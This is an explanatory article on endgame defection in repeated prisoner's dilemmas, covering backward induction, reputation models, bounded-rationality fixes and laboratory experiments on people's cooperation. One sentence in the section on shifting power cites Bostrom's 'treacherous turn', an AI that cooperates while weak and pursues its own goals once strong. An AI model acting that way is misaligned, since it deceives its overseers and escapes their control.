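# Endgame defection and instrumentally learned reciprocity

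## Repeated games and two reasons to cooperate

Endgame defection occurs when an agent that expects little or no further interaction with its partner stops cooperating. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study it with repeated games, models in which the same players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened before. What an agent does when cooperation no longer benefits it depends on why it was cooperating, and two agents with different reasons can behave identically for a long time.

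The question also applies to artificial agents. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built game-playing agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Their agents start by cooperating and respond to a partner's defection by defecting just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. A partner that considers only its own payoff then does best to cooperate, as long as enough of the game remains for the punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting.

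### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Four letters stand for what a player can earn: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a partner who cooperates, and S for cooperating with a partner who defects. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs are as follows (the row player's comes first):

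| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, state the two usual requirements on the payoffs. The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. The inequality 2R > T + S ensures that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other, which here would give each player an average of 2.5 per round.

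The prisoner's dilemma was a repeated game from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, in early 1950 Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this payoff structure one hundred times in a row, to find out whether players would learn to reach the equilibrium. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners and their sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

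The stage game is the single round that players repeat. They can repeat it in two basic ways. In a fixed-length game, the number of rounds, called the horizon, H, is set in advance and known to the players. In a random-length game, another round follows each round with continuation probability δ. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ), so a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, the same as a game with H = 10. In the tenth round, however, players in the fixed-length game know that no more rounds will follow, while players in the random-length game still expect nine more, as they did in the first round.

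Economists usually call the game with a continuation probability "infinitely repeated" because no round is certain to be the last, whereas Ichinose and Masuda call it "finitely repeated" because it will almost surely stop. Economists also read δ as a discount factor, which measures how much a player cares about later payoffs compared with present ones. The arithmetic is the same whether δ is a continuation probability or a discount factor.

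### When the future is long enough

Repetition allows a player to make cooperation conditional on earlier moves. Under grim trigger, the harshest such strategy, the player cooperates until the first defection and always defects after that. Under tit-for-tat, which is milder, the player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, so a partner who starts cooperating again gets cooperation back one round later.

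Suppose that two grim-trigger players meet in a game with continuation probability δ. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on. If both keep cooperating, each expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns T in this round. From the next round on the partner defects, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too, which brings P in every round that follows. The defector therefore expects

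T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each later round. At δ = 0.5 the expected number of later rounds is one, so the gain and loss cancel out and both courses are worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At δ = 0.3 cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the threat of permanent punishment no longer deters defection. The calculation is the same in every round because the expected number of later rounds never changes.

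Ichinose and Masuda note that the same threshold makes tit-for-tat stable against a player who always defects. A longer expected future is needed to deter a partner who defects once, accepts one round of retaliation and then goes back to cooperating, because the punishment is milder. Over the two rounds, this partner gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3 from cooperating. Defecting once is therefore better for the partner whenever 5 > 3 + 3δ, that is, for any δ below two thirds.

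Milder retaliation can help when players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Lerer and Peysakhovich list among tit-for-tat's merits that it offers a way back to cooperation, and it does if the partner accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. But if both players use tit-for-tat, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern.

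Cooperation can last when the condition holds, but players may still not cooperate. Always defecting is also an equilibrium at any value of δ, since neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. When the future weighs enough, selfish players can support a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium, as results known as folk theorems show. Human players nonetheless respond to the threshold. Pooling data from many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. In their earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in the treatments where no equilibrium could support it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the condition is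 necessary for experienced players to cooperate.

### Instrumental and terminal reciprocity

The derivation does not require a grim-trigger player to care about its partner, fairness or promises. The player cooperates because defecting would earn it less overall. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that two such players earn as much as two unconditional cooperators, although their policies do not cooperate in every situation. The threat that sustains their cooperation applies to situations that never arise while both cooperate.

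Instrumental reciprocity is returning cooperation only because doing so brings later benefits. Terminal reciprocity, which experimenters often call strong reciprocity, is returning cooperation for its own sake or for the partner's, even when no later benefit follows. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) uses a similar distinction, taken from the economist Joel Sobel. It calls reciprocity intrinsic when a partner's kind act makes the recipient want to be kind in return. This motive depends on how the partner has behaved, whereas the instrumental motive depends on what the partner will do next. The paper treats altruism, a fixed concern for the other player's payoff, separately from intrinsic reciprocity, but "terminal" as defined here covers cooperation returned for either reason.

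They make the difference precise with a game of favors. In each period chance draws one payoff for each player. The two payoffs always add up to more than zero, but one of them may be negative. Both players then approve or veto the draw, and a single veto leaves both with nothing. Approving a negative payoff for oneself is a favor to the other player, and Cabral and colleagues write down a different rule for each reason to grant it:

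- An altruist approves when its own payoff plus some fraction of the partner's is positive.
- A player moved by kindness also gives weight to the partner's record. Accepting a loss of 60 points adds 0.60 to a player's kindness score, for example, while refusing the same loss takes away 0.40.
- An instrumental player approves any loss up to a limit. In the best equilibrium that trigger strategies can support, this limit rises with δ, and at δ = 0 it is zero.

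Only the limit in the instrumental rule depends on δ. Suppose a draw would make one player lose 20 points and the other gain 60. An altruist who values the partner's points half as much as their own approves the draw in any period, including the last. An instrumental player whose limit is 30 also approves it, but vetoes it in the last period, when the limit falls to zero. The rules for altruism and kindness assume that players ignore the future, which real people presumably do not. Even so, the formulas show that the disagreement is about whether players still grant favors that lose them points as δ goes to zero.

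### Two agents that differ in one round

The same contrast appears in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game with H = 10, suppose two agents each face a partner who plays tit-for-tat throughout. One agent also plays tit-for-tat in all ten rounds because it values returning cooperation. The other plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. The forum post *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* calls this second strategy TFT-1.

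| | Rounds 1 to 9 | Round 10 | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal reciprocator** | cooperates | cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| **Instrumental reciprocator** | cooperates | defects | 32 | 27 |

An observer who stops watching after round 9 has two identical records. The instrumental agent cooperated in those rounds because that was the most profitable choice. If it had also defected in round 9, its partner would have retaliated in round 10, and the agent's total would have been 30 instead of 32, the most any strategy can earn against this partner.

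The two agents also act alike against a partner who always defects, since both cooperate in the first round and defect in the other nine. They act differently only when the partner cooperated in round 9 and the agent knows that round 10 is the last. In a game that continues with a high and constant δ, no round is known to be the last, and the two may never differ.

Players face the same difficulty as the observer. Johnsen and Kvaløy write in *You always meet twice* that a player in a repeated game does not know whether a reciprocal action has an intrinsic or an instrumental motive. Cabral and colleagues designed two of their four treatments to address this problem. Chance decided when the game would end, but the experimenters told the players when they had reached the last period.

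An agent's reciprocity can be both instrumental and terminal. Suppose an agent values returning cooperation at v points, on top of the payoffs in the table. In a known last round it compares 3 + v with 5, so it cooperates only if v is at least 2. In a continuing game against grim trigger, the threshold for δ becomes (T − R − v)/(T − P). An agent with v = 1 therefore needs a δ of only 0.25 to keep cooperating, half of what a purely instrumental agent needs, but it still defects in the last round because 3 + 1 is less than 5. A single defection at the end thus shows only that any terminal motive the agent had was worth less than the 2 points it gained by defecting.

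### Where the strategy comes from

Biologists turned to reciprocity to explain how natural selection could favor helping unrelated animals. Such help leaves the helper worse off, so selection should favor animals that take help and give none. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers presented a model in which selection can work against these cheaters. He applied it to cleaning symbioses, in which one animal cleans another, to birds' warning cries, and to human reciprocity, including the psychology that regulates it. Ten years later, Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton proposed tit-for-tat for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Lerer and Peysakhovich later modeled their own agents on that strategy.

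In an evolutionary account, the benefit of reciprocity explains why the disposition to reciprocate spread, but not what the resulting animal or person wants. Selection for beneficial cooperation could produce a creature that calculates future benefits, or one that simply likes those who have helped it, provided that both did equally well in the conditions in which they evolved.

### Two ways for cooperation to stop paying

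The continuation condition also shows how instrumental cooperation could end. One way is for the expected future to shrink. If δ drops from 0.9 to 0.4, it falls below the threshold of 0.5 and the instrumental agent defects. A known last round is the extreme case, with δ = 0, and backward induction, which solves a game from its last round to its first, extends the defection to earlier rounds.

The other possibility is that the balance of power shifts while the continuation probability stays the same. P, the agent's payoff after cooperation breaks down, rises as the agent comes to need its partner less. If P rises from 1 to 2, the required δ rises from 0.5 to two thirds; at 2.5 it is 0.8. As P approaches R, the required δ approaches 1, and beyond that point the agent prefers a breakdown to cooperation. The effect is similar if the partner loses the means to retaliate. If the partner must keep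 cooperating whatever happens, the agent can collect 5 in every round instead of 3, and no continuation probability gives it an instrumental reason to stop defecting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough, is an example of such a shift in power.

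## Why a known last round undoes cooperation in theory

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, only a defection in round 10 can't affect later play. The instrumental reciprocator in the previous section defected only in that round because its partner played tit-for-tat throughout. If both players are self-interested and know when the game ends, standard game theory predicts that they will defect in all ten rounds.

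### Ten rounds solved from the end

Backward induction starts with round 10. Nothing follows it, so the players treat it as a single prisoner's dilemma. Each defects and gets 1 point, whatever they did in rounds 1 to 9.

In round 9 both players can foresee this. Each will get 1 point in round 10 regardless of what it does now, so each can add that point to every outcome of round 9:

| Rounds 9 and 10 together | Column player cooperates in round 9 | Column player defects in round 9 |
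|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates in round 9** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **Row player defects in round 9** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change which choice earns more. Defection earns 6 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects, so both players defect in round 9 as well. In round 8 they expect two more rounds of mutual defection, so they add 2 points to every outcome. In round 1 they add 9 points, and defection is still better. Each player ends up with 10 points, whereas each would have earned 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

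Threats cannot help, because a player can punish defection in round 9 only by defecting in round 10, and its partner already expects that whatever happens in round 9.

Threshold strategies, which cooperate conditionally until a chosen round and defect from then on, show the same logic step by step. Suppose both players plan to defect only in round 10. Each then gets 9 × 3 + 1 = 28. A player who instead starts defecting in round 9 gets 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30, and the partner cannot punish this because it was already going to defect in round 10. If the partner also moves to round 9, the first player does better by defecting from round 8. This process, called unraveling, continues until the first defection is in round 1, and each step gains 2 points for the player who takes it.

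Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, state that always defecting is the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Nash equilibrium is less demanding. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that it allows plans that include some cooperation in situations that never arise. Under either definition, both players defect in every round. People in experiments begin far from this prediction, but Embrey and colleagues found that their first defections come earlier with experience.

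### What the argument assumes

The argument needs a commonly known last round, self-interested payoffs and common knowledge of rationality. Something is common knowledge when each player knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit.

The argument for defecting in every round works only if the number of rounds is common knowledge, which requires more than both players knowing it. A player who knows that the game stops after round 10, but suspects that its partner expects an eleventh, cannot be sure what the partner will do in round 10. Neyman showed in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. Even so, a self-interested player who learns that the current round is the last will defect.

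The payoffs matter because the induction starts from the certainty that both players will defect in round 10. Mutual defection is no longer certain if both players value cooperation for its own sake enough to forgo the gain from a last defection, and both know this. If they value it less than that, they still defect in round 10 and the argument holds.

Common knowledge of rationality is the most contested assumption. According to Sugden's (1991) survey of rational choice theory, game theorists usually take it to mean that the players have common knowledge of three things: the mathematical description of the game, the fact that each player maximizes expected utility given its beliefs about what the other will do, and every theorem that can be proved about the game.

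The induction needs one more layer of this knowledge for each earlier round. To defect in round 10, a player need only be rational. To defect in round 9 on the grounds given above, it must also know that its partner is rational and will defect in round 10. For round 8, it must also know that its partner knows the player is rational. Round 1 requires nine such layers. A player who is confident of only two layers has a reason to defect in rounds 8, 9 and 10, but the induction gives it no reason to defect earlier.

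### What to infer from a move the theory excludes

Suppose the partner cooperates in round 1, which backward induction rules out. The player must now choose a move for round 2. If it treats the cooperation as a mistake, it should defect. If it thinks the partner may keep cooperating as long as the player does too, it may earn more by cooperating for a while. And if the partner foresaw this response, cooperating in round 1 was sensible.

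Asheim and Brunnschweiler (*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, 2022) trace this puzzle to work by Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny in the 1980s. Pettit and Sugden (*The Backward Induction Paradox*, 1989) raised it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Asheim and Brunnschweiler, Pettit and Sugden found constant defection intuitively implausible because a player might cooperate to signal willingness to cooperate again, and both players might then play tit-for-tat for some time.

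Much of the later debate uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns and can see every earlier move. In Sugden's version, player A can stop at once, which leaves both with nothing, or pay £1 so that the bank gives B £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives A £10. Finally, A can stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives B another £10. Backward reasoning starts from this last move, where A would stop to keep £9 instead of £8. B, expecting this, would stop one move earlier to keep £10 instead of £9. A, expecting that, would stop at the first move to avoid losing £1. If each player had paid once and A had then stopped, both would have £9.

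Sugden asks what A should expect if it passes anyway. B has just seen a move that common knowledge of rationality rules out, and might conclude that A is irrational, or that A believes B to be irrational. Let p be the probability B now assigns to A passing again at the final move. Stopping gives B £10, while passing gives 9(1 − p) + 19p = 9 + 10p, so B should pass if p is greater than one tenth. The backward induction solution therefore holds only if p is at most one tenth. But the premises describe rational players, and they don't determine how often an irrational player errs. Sugden concludes that in some games we cannot assume common knowledge of rationality.

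Robert Aumann (1995) defended the classical conclusion in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proving that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information. In these games, such as the centipede, players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The theorem as stated does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose players choose simultaneously in each round. The proof also uses a strong notion of rationality, in which players would choose rationally even at points they know they will never reach.

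Critics objected that such a point could be reached only if someone had already acted irrationally. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann called this objection unsound, then gave a proof for the centipede that avoids the issue by requiring rationality only at points that play actually reaches. Suppose the furthest point that play can reach under common knowledge of rationality comes after the first move. The player who moves just before it knows that the partner will stop there, and would earn more by stopping first. Passing would then be irrational at a point that play does reach, which contradicts the assumption of rationality. So the furthest point must be the first move, where A stops.

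In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore accepts that such conclusions follow from their premises but disputes their significance. He argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if it left. Leaving would give the other players evidence that it is irrational, and they would be foolish to ignore that evidence when planning their replies. Aumann insisted that his 1995 theorem makes no claim about behavior off the path. For Binmore, a theory cannot show that staying on the path is rational unless it covers what would happen if a player left.

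Later work narrowed the disagreement. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, which seemed to contradict Aumann. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, built a model in which both results are true under suitable assumptions. The difference lies in how one reads the conditional "if the player were to reach this point, it would be rational there". One can imagine the surprising move while still believing that the player is rational, or let the move change that belief. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that a suitable reinterpretation of "knowledge" justifies Aumann's claim. Another reply to Pettit and Sugden, *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999), defends the case for constant defection from a weaker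 premise. The players need not believe that they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they do not believe that they will be irrational.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that the paradox arises only if some player moves more than once. They take a three-move centipede game and give the final move to a third player with the same payoffs as the first. If the second player treats the other two players' choices as independent, she learns nothing about the third player from a surprising opening move, and backward induction holds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet in every round, so a surprise in round 1 can be evidence about round 2.

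Aumann's theorems establish what happens if common knowledge of rationality holds. They do not cover what a player should do after its partner has unexpectedly cooperated, and on this question Sugden and Binmore have the stronger argument. The right response depends on what kinds of partner exist and how common they are, which cannot be derived from axioms about rational players. The dispute concerns only rounds 1 to 9, because in round 10 a self-interested player defects whatever it has inferred about its partner.

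### Doubt about the partner in a two-round game

In the model by Kreps and colleagues, one player starts out believing there is a small probability that its partner can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, the partner is self-interested and knows that it is. A two-round game is enough to show how this doubt can make cooperation profitable.

Let p be the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat. The doubting player is self-interested, so it defects in round 2 whatever happens, and its only real decision is what to do in round 1. The table gives its total over both rounds, against tit-for-tat and against two ways in which a self-interested partner might behave:

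| The doubting player's plan | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Self-interested partner defects twice | Self-interested partner cooperates, then defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, then defect** | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| **Defect twice** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

If a self-interested partner would defect at once, cooperating first has an expected value of 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p. Defecting twice has an expected value of 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p. Cooperating first is at least as good when 1 + 7p ≥ 2 + 4p, or p ≥ 1/3.

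If a self-interested partner would also cooperate first, cooperating first is worth 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p, and defecting twice is worth 6 against either type of partner. Cooperating first is therefore justified when 4 + 4p ≥ 6, or p ≥ 1/2. The self-interested partner's cooperation makes this condition harder to meet, because defecting in round 1 gains 2 points against a cooperator but saves only 1 against a defector.

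In this small game, a self-interested partner has no reason to cooperate in round 1 if it knows that the doubting player is self-interested. It foresees defection in round 2 and so defects in round 1, which makes 1/3 the relevant threshold. The threshold of 1/2 matters when both players are in doubt. Suppose each player is a tit-for-tat player with probability p. At p = 1/2 or above, two self-interested players can both cooperate in round 1 because each hopes to exploit a tit-for-tat partner in round 2. Below 1/3, they both defect. In between, the equilibrium is mixed, and each cooperates in round 1 with probability 2p/(1 − p) − 1, which is one third when p = 0.4.

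Cooperation in round 1 also shows that the partner plays tit-for-tat, but only if self-interested partners defect at once. If they cooperate first, both types make the same opening move, so the probability that the partner will return cooperation in round 2 is still p.

### How a small doubt supports a long stretch of cooperation

In a long game, a doubt much smaller than one third is enough to sustain cooperation, because it gives the self-interested partner a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. The proof by Kreps and colleagues develops this reason in stages.

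If it becomes common knowledge that the partner is self-interested, backward induction applies and both players defect to the end. A self-interested partner reveals itself as soon as it makes a move tit-for-tat would not make. It can therefore earn at most 5 points in one round by defecting against a cooperator, followed by 1 point in each remaining round.

The doubting player can cooperate until the partner first defects, and defect from then on. With the payoffs used here, this earns it 2 points more per round than mutual defection if the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the partner is self-interested, it loses at most 1 point, in the single round where it cooperates and the partner does not. With n rounds left and a probability p that the partner plays tit-for-tat, the plan's expected gain over mutual defection is at least 2pn − 1 points. When p = 0.1 and n = 100, that is 19 points.

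A self-interested partner who keeps playing tit-for-tat finishes within 5 points of the doubting player, because tit-for-tat never falls behind by more than one unanswered defection. The partner therefore shares in the gains from continued cooperation. While enough rounds remain, those gains exceed what a single defection would bring, so the partner imitates tit-for-tat with certainty.

Kreps and colleagues derive a limit on how long before the end defection can begin. It applies to every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. With the payoffs used here, the limit is 6/p + 3 rounds. At p = 0.1, neither player defects while more than 63 rounds remain, however long the game is, so a game of 1,000 rounds has at least 937 rounds of cooperation. At p = 0.01, the limit is 603 rounds. These limits are loose. For slightly different payoffs and a partner certain to be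 playing tit-for-tat, the formula allows ten rounds of defection, although one would expect defection only in the last round.

During the long cooperative stretch, the doubting player learns nothing about its partner, because a tit-for-tat partner and a self-interested one behave identically. An estimate of 10 percent in round 1 is still 10 percent after 900 rounds of cooperation. Near the end, the self-interested partner no longer has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues describe play in these rounds as very complex and do not solve it in full. But a self-interested player defects in the final round, so doubt about the partner's type postpones defection without preventing it.

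Players in the model can cooperate even when no one is deceived. Suppose one player knows that its partner is self-interested, but the partner is not sure that the first player knows this. The partner still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of being believed, and the first player acts as if it believed the imitation, since this serves its interests too. Kreps and colleagues show that the pattern survives further layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows. As long as the partner's self-interest is not common knowledge, cooperation until near the end remains rational.

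They also consider a variant in which each player thinks there is a small probability that the other enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. In the terms used earlier, each suspects the other of a terminal motive worth more than 2 points. An equilibrium then exists in which self-interested players cooperate until the last few rounds, but it depends on self-fulfilling expectations, and equilibria without long-run cooperation also exist. The doubt must also be mutual. If one player is known to be self-interested, its partner expects defection in the final round, and even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation gains nothing by cooperating alone. Backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round. A tit-for-tat player, by contrast, answers cooperation with cooperation whatever it expects its partner to do next.

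### Other ways to restore cooperation

Roy Radner relaxed the assumption that players maximize their payoffs exactly. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) studies firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce and accept profits close to what their best response would earn. The result is called an epsilon-equilibrium, where epsilon is the shortfall a player tolerates. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two grim-trigger players earn 30 points each, while the best reply to grim trigger earns 32. The shortfall is 2 points in total, or 0.2 per round. The total stays the same in longer games, so over 1,000 rounds the shortfall is 0.002 per round, and players who ignore differences that small can cooperate throughout.

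Whether they also cooperate in the last round depends on how they measure the shortfall. If they average it over the whole game, they can cooperate to the end. If they reconsider in each round and average over the rounds that remain, the average shortfall eventually exceeds their tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 points per round, grim trigger stops being good enough once fewer than 20 rounds are left, and the players need a threshold strategy that defects near the end. Even a player who cooperates in round 10 out of tolerance has no terminal motive for doing so, and might defect with the same tolerance if the gain from the last defection rose from 2 points to 200.

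Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) limits what strategies can keep track of by modeling players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the current state and the partner's move together determine the next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

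A machine needs at least ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. As long as both players cooperate, it receives the same input every round, so it can tell rounds apart only by changing state. If both have cooperated for nine rounds, a machine with nine or fewer states must be back in an earlier state by round 10, so it cooperates again. The latest it can first defect is round 9. Against grim trigger, defecting in round 9 yields 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30, the same as constant cooperation. Two grim-trigger machines are therefore in equilibrium in the ten-round game if no available machine has more than nine states.

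Here the machine does not defect in the last round either, even though its payoffs count only its own gain. It cooperates in round 10 because it cannot distinguish that round from earlier ones. With a tenth state, or a signal marking the final round, it could again profit by defecting at the end.

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) kept fully rational players and a known end but changed the game played in each round. Its results apply when that game has several equilibria that differ in value to the players. Players can then base their last-round choices on earlier play, which is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

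Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has a third action, withdrawing. A player who withdraws gets −2, and a partner who does not also withdraw gets −3. If one player withdraws, the other does best to withdraw too, so mutual withdrawal is a second equilibrium, worth 3 points less to each player than mutual defection. In a two-round game, the players can now plan to cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and withdraw if anyone did not. Following the plan earns 3 + 1 = 4, while defecting in round 1 earns 5 − 2 = 3. The threat to withdraw is credible because withdrawing is a best reply to a partner who withdraws.

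Cooperation still stops before the end. In the last round, the players must play an equilibrium of the stage game. Mutual cooperation is not one, so they defect even if both have cooperated in every earlier round. This changes only if the payoffs for cooperation itself change. If both players are known to value returned cooperation at an extra 3 points, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, more than the 5 from exploiting a cooperator. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium of the stage game alongside mutual defection, so it can last through round 10.

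## How people's cooperation breaks down near the end

Backward induction predicts that players will defect in every round of a game when everyone knows which round is last. People usually don't do this the first time they play, but they might learn to defect with practice. Researchers test this by having the same people play a whole game, such as ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, many times, with a new partner for each game. Two experiments of this kind had opposite results.

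### Two experiments with opposite trends

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 economics and business students played 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their decisions over an intercom. They wrote down their reasons and what they expected their partner to do.

The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the first five games, only 18 percent of games followed a pattern in which both players cooperated from the start for at least four rounds, and once either of them defected, both defected until the end. By the last five games, 96 percent did, according to the *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017).

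Once the students had learned the pattern, they planned to defect earlier and earlier. The average planned round of first defection fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. Selten and Stoecker counted a plan to cooperate throughout as round 11. The average fell in all six separate groups of students, though by the last game it was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. These figures are partly estimates, because when the partner defected first, the researchers had to infer the student's plan from the written comments or from earlier games.

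In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. In one treatment, 14 people played 20 games of ten rounds each. Embrey and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and reported that the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. The share of players who cooperated in the first round rose from 36 to 86 percent.

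The payoffs can't explain the disagreement, because they were almost the same. In both experiments, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator was about 1.7 times the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. But the averages cover different games. Selten and Stoecker's start at the 13th game and include only games in which cooperation had become established, while Andreoni and Miller's start at the first game and include pairs in which someone defected immediately.

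### Learning to use a threshold

Embrey and colleagues pooled the data on 340 people from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's but not Selten and Stoecker's. The games in these experiments had between two and ten rounds. Most participants had played too few games to show what long experience does, and the payoffs varied little, so the researchers also ran an experiment of their own with students at New York University. They used two sets of payoffs and two horizons, which makes four treatments:

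| | T | R | P | S | Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy payoffs** | 63 | 51 | 39 | 22 | 4 and 8 rounds |
| **Difficult payoffs** | 87 | 51 | 39 | 5 | 4 and 8 rounds |

Each student took part in one treatment and played 20 or 30 games, with a randomly chosen partner in each.

In the new experiment and in all the earlier ones that could be checked, people came to use threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 8 plays grim trigger in rounds 1 to 7 and defects from round 8 on. A threshold of 1 means always defecting, and a threshold beyond the last round means playing grim trigger throughout. In the earlier experiments, the share of play consistent with some threshold strategy rose from 52 percent in the first game to 79 percent in the last. In the new experiment, it rose from 60 to 85 percent.

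Before people settle on a threshold, they often defect, return to cooperation and defect again. These early defections lower the average round of first defection, so the average rises as they become rarer. Suppose a player plans to defect from round 8 but, while still learning the game, has a one in ten chance of defecting in each earlier round. If the partner never defects first, the player's first defection comes in round 5.7 on average. Some games later, the player stops experimenting and plans to defect from round 7. The average rises from 5.7 to 7, even though the player now plans to defect one round earlier.

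Embrey and colleagues found both kinds of learning in the eight-round treatment with easy payoffs. Cooperation rose to almost 90 percent in round 1 but fell in the last round. Across all pairs, the first defection came in round 5.3 on average, in both the first and second halves of the experiment. Among pairs who had both cooperated in round 1, it came earlier as they gained experience. Excluding round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down became earlier by about one round for every ten games.

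The same process appears in Andreoni and Miller's data. Cooperation in the last round fell quickly. In earlier rounds it rose at first, then fell once cooperation in the following round had become rare. Participants were unlearning early defection faster than they were learning to defect before their partners, so the average round of first defection moved later.

The number of games in an experiment therefore affects its conclusion. In the easy eight-round treatment, players cooperated in 48 percent of all rounds in the first game, 61 percent in the eighth and 52 percent in the thirtieth. Researchers who had stopped after eight games would have reported that experience makes people more cooperative.

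### Why thresholds move earlier

The best reply to a partner with a threshold of m is a threshold of m − 1. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player in a ten-round game whose partner has a threshold of 8 can earn the following:

| Player's threshold | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 × 3 + 5 + 4 × 1 | 24 |
| 7 | 6 × 3 + 5 + 3 × 1 | 26 |
| 8 | 7 × 3 + 3 × 1 | 24 |
| 9 or later | 7 × 3 + 0 + 2 × 1 | 23 |

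Moving the first defection from round 8 to round 7 gains 2 points, the same gain that drives unraveling in theory. Moving it to round 6 brings the 5-point payoff one round sooner but replaces a round of mutual cooperation with one of mutual defection, which loses 2 points.

People seem to take this step without following the argument to its end. Kagel and McGee had teams of two play the game and recorded their discussions. Embrey and colleagues report that these teams tried to defect one round before their opponents but did not account for opponents thinking the same way. In later games, each team finds that others have also started defecting earlier, so it moves its own defection earlier again. Cooperation can unravel this way if players just learn from experience and think one step ahead, whereas defecting in round 1 of the first game would require the nine layers of knowledge about each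 other's rationality described earlier.

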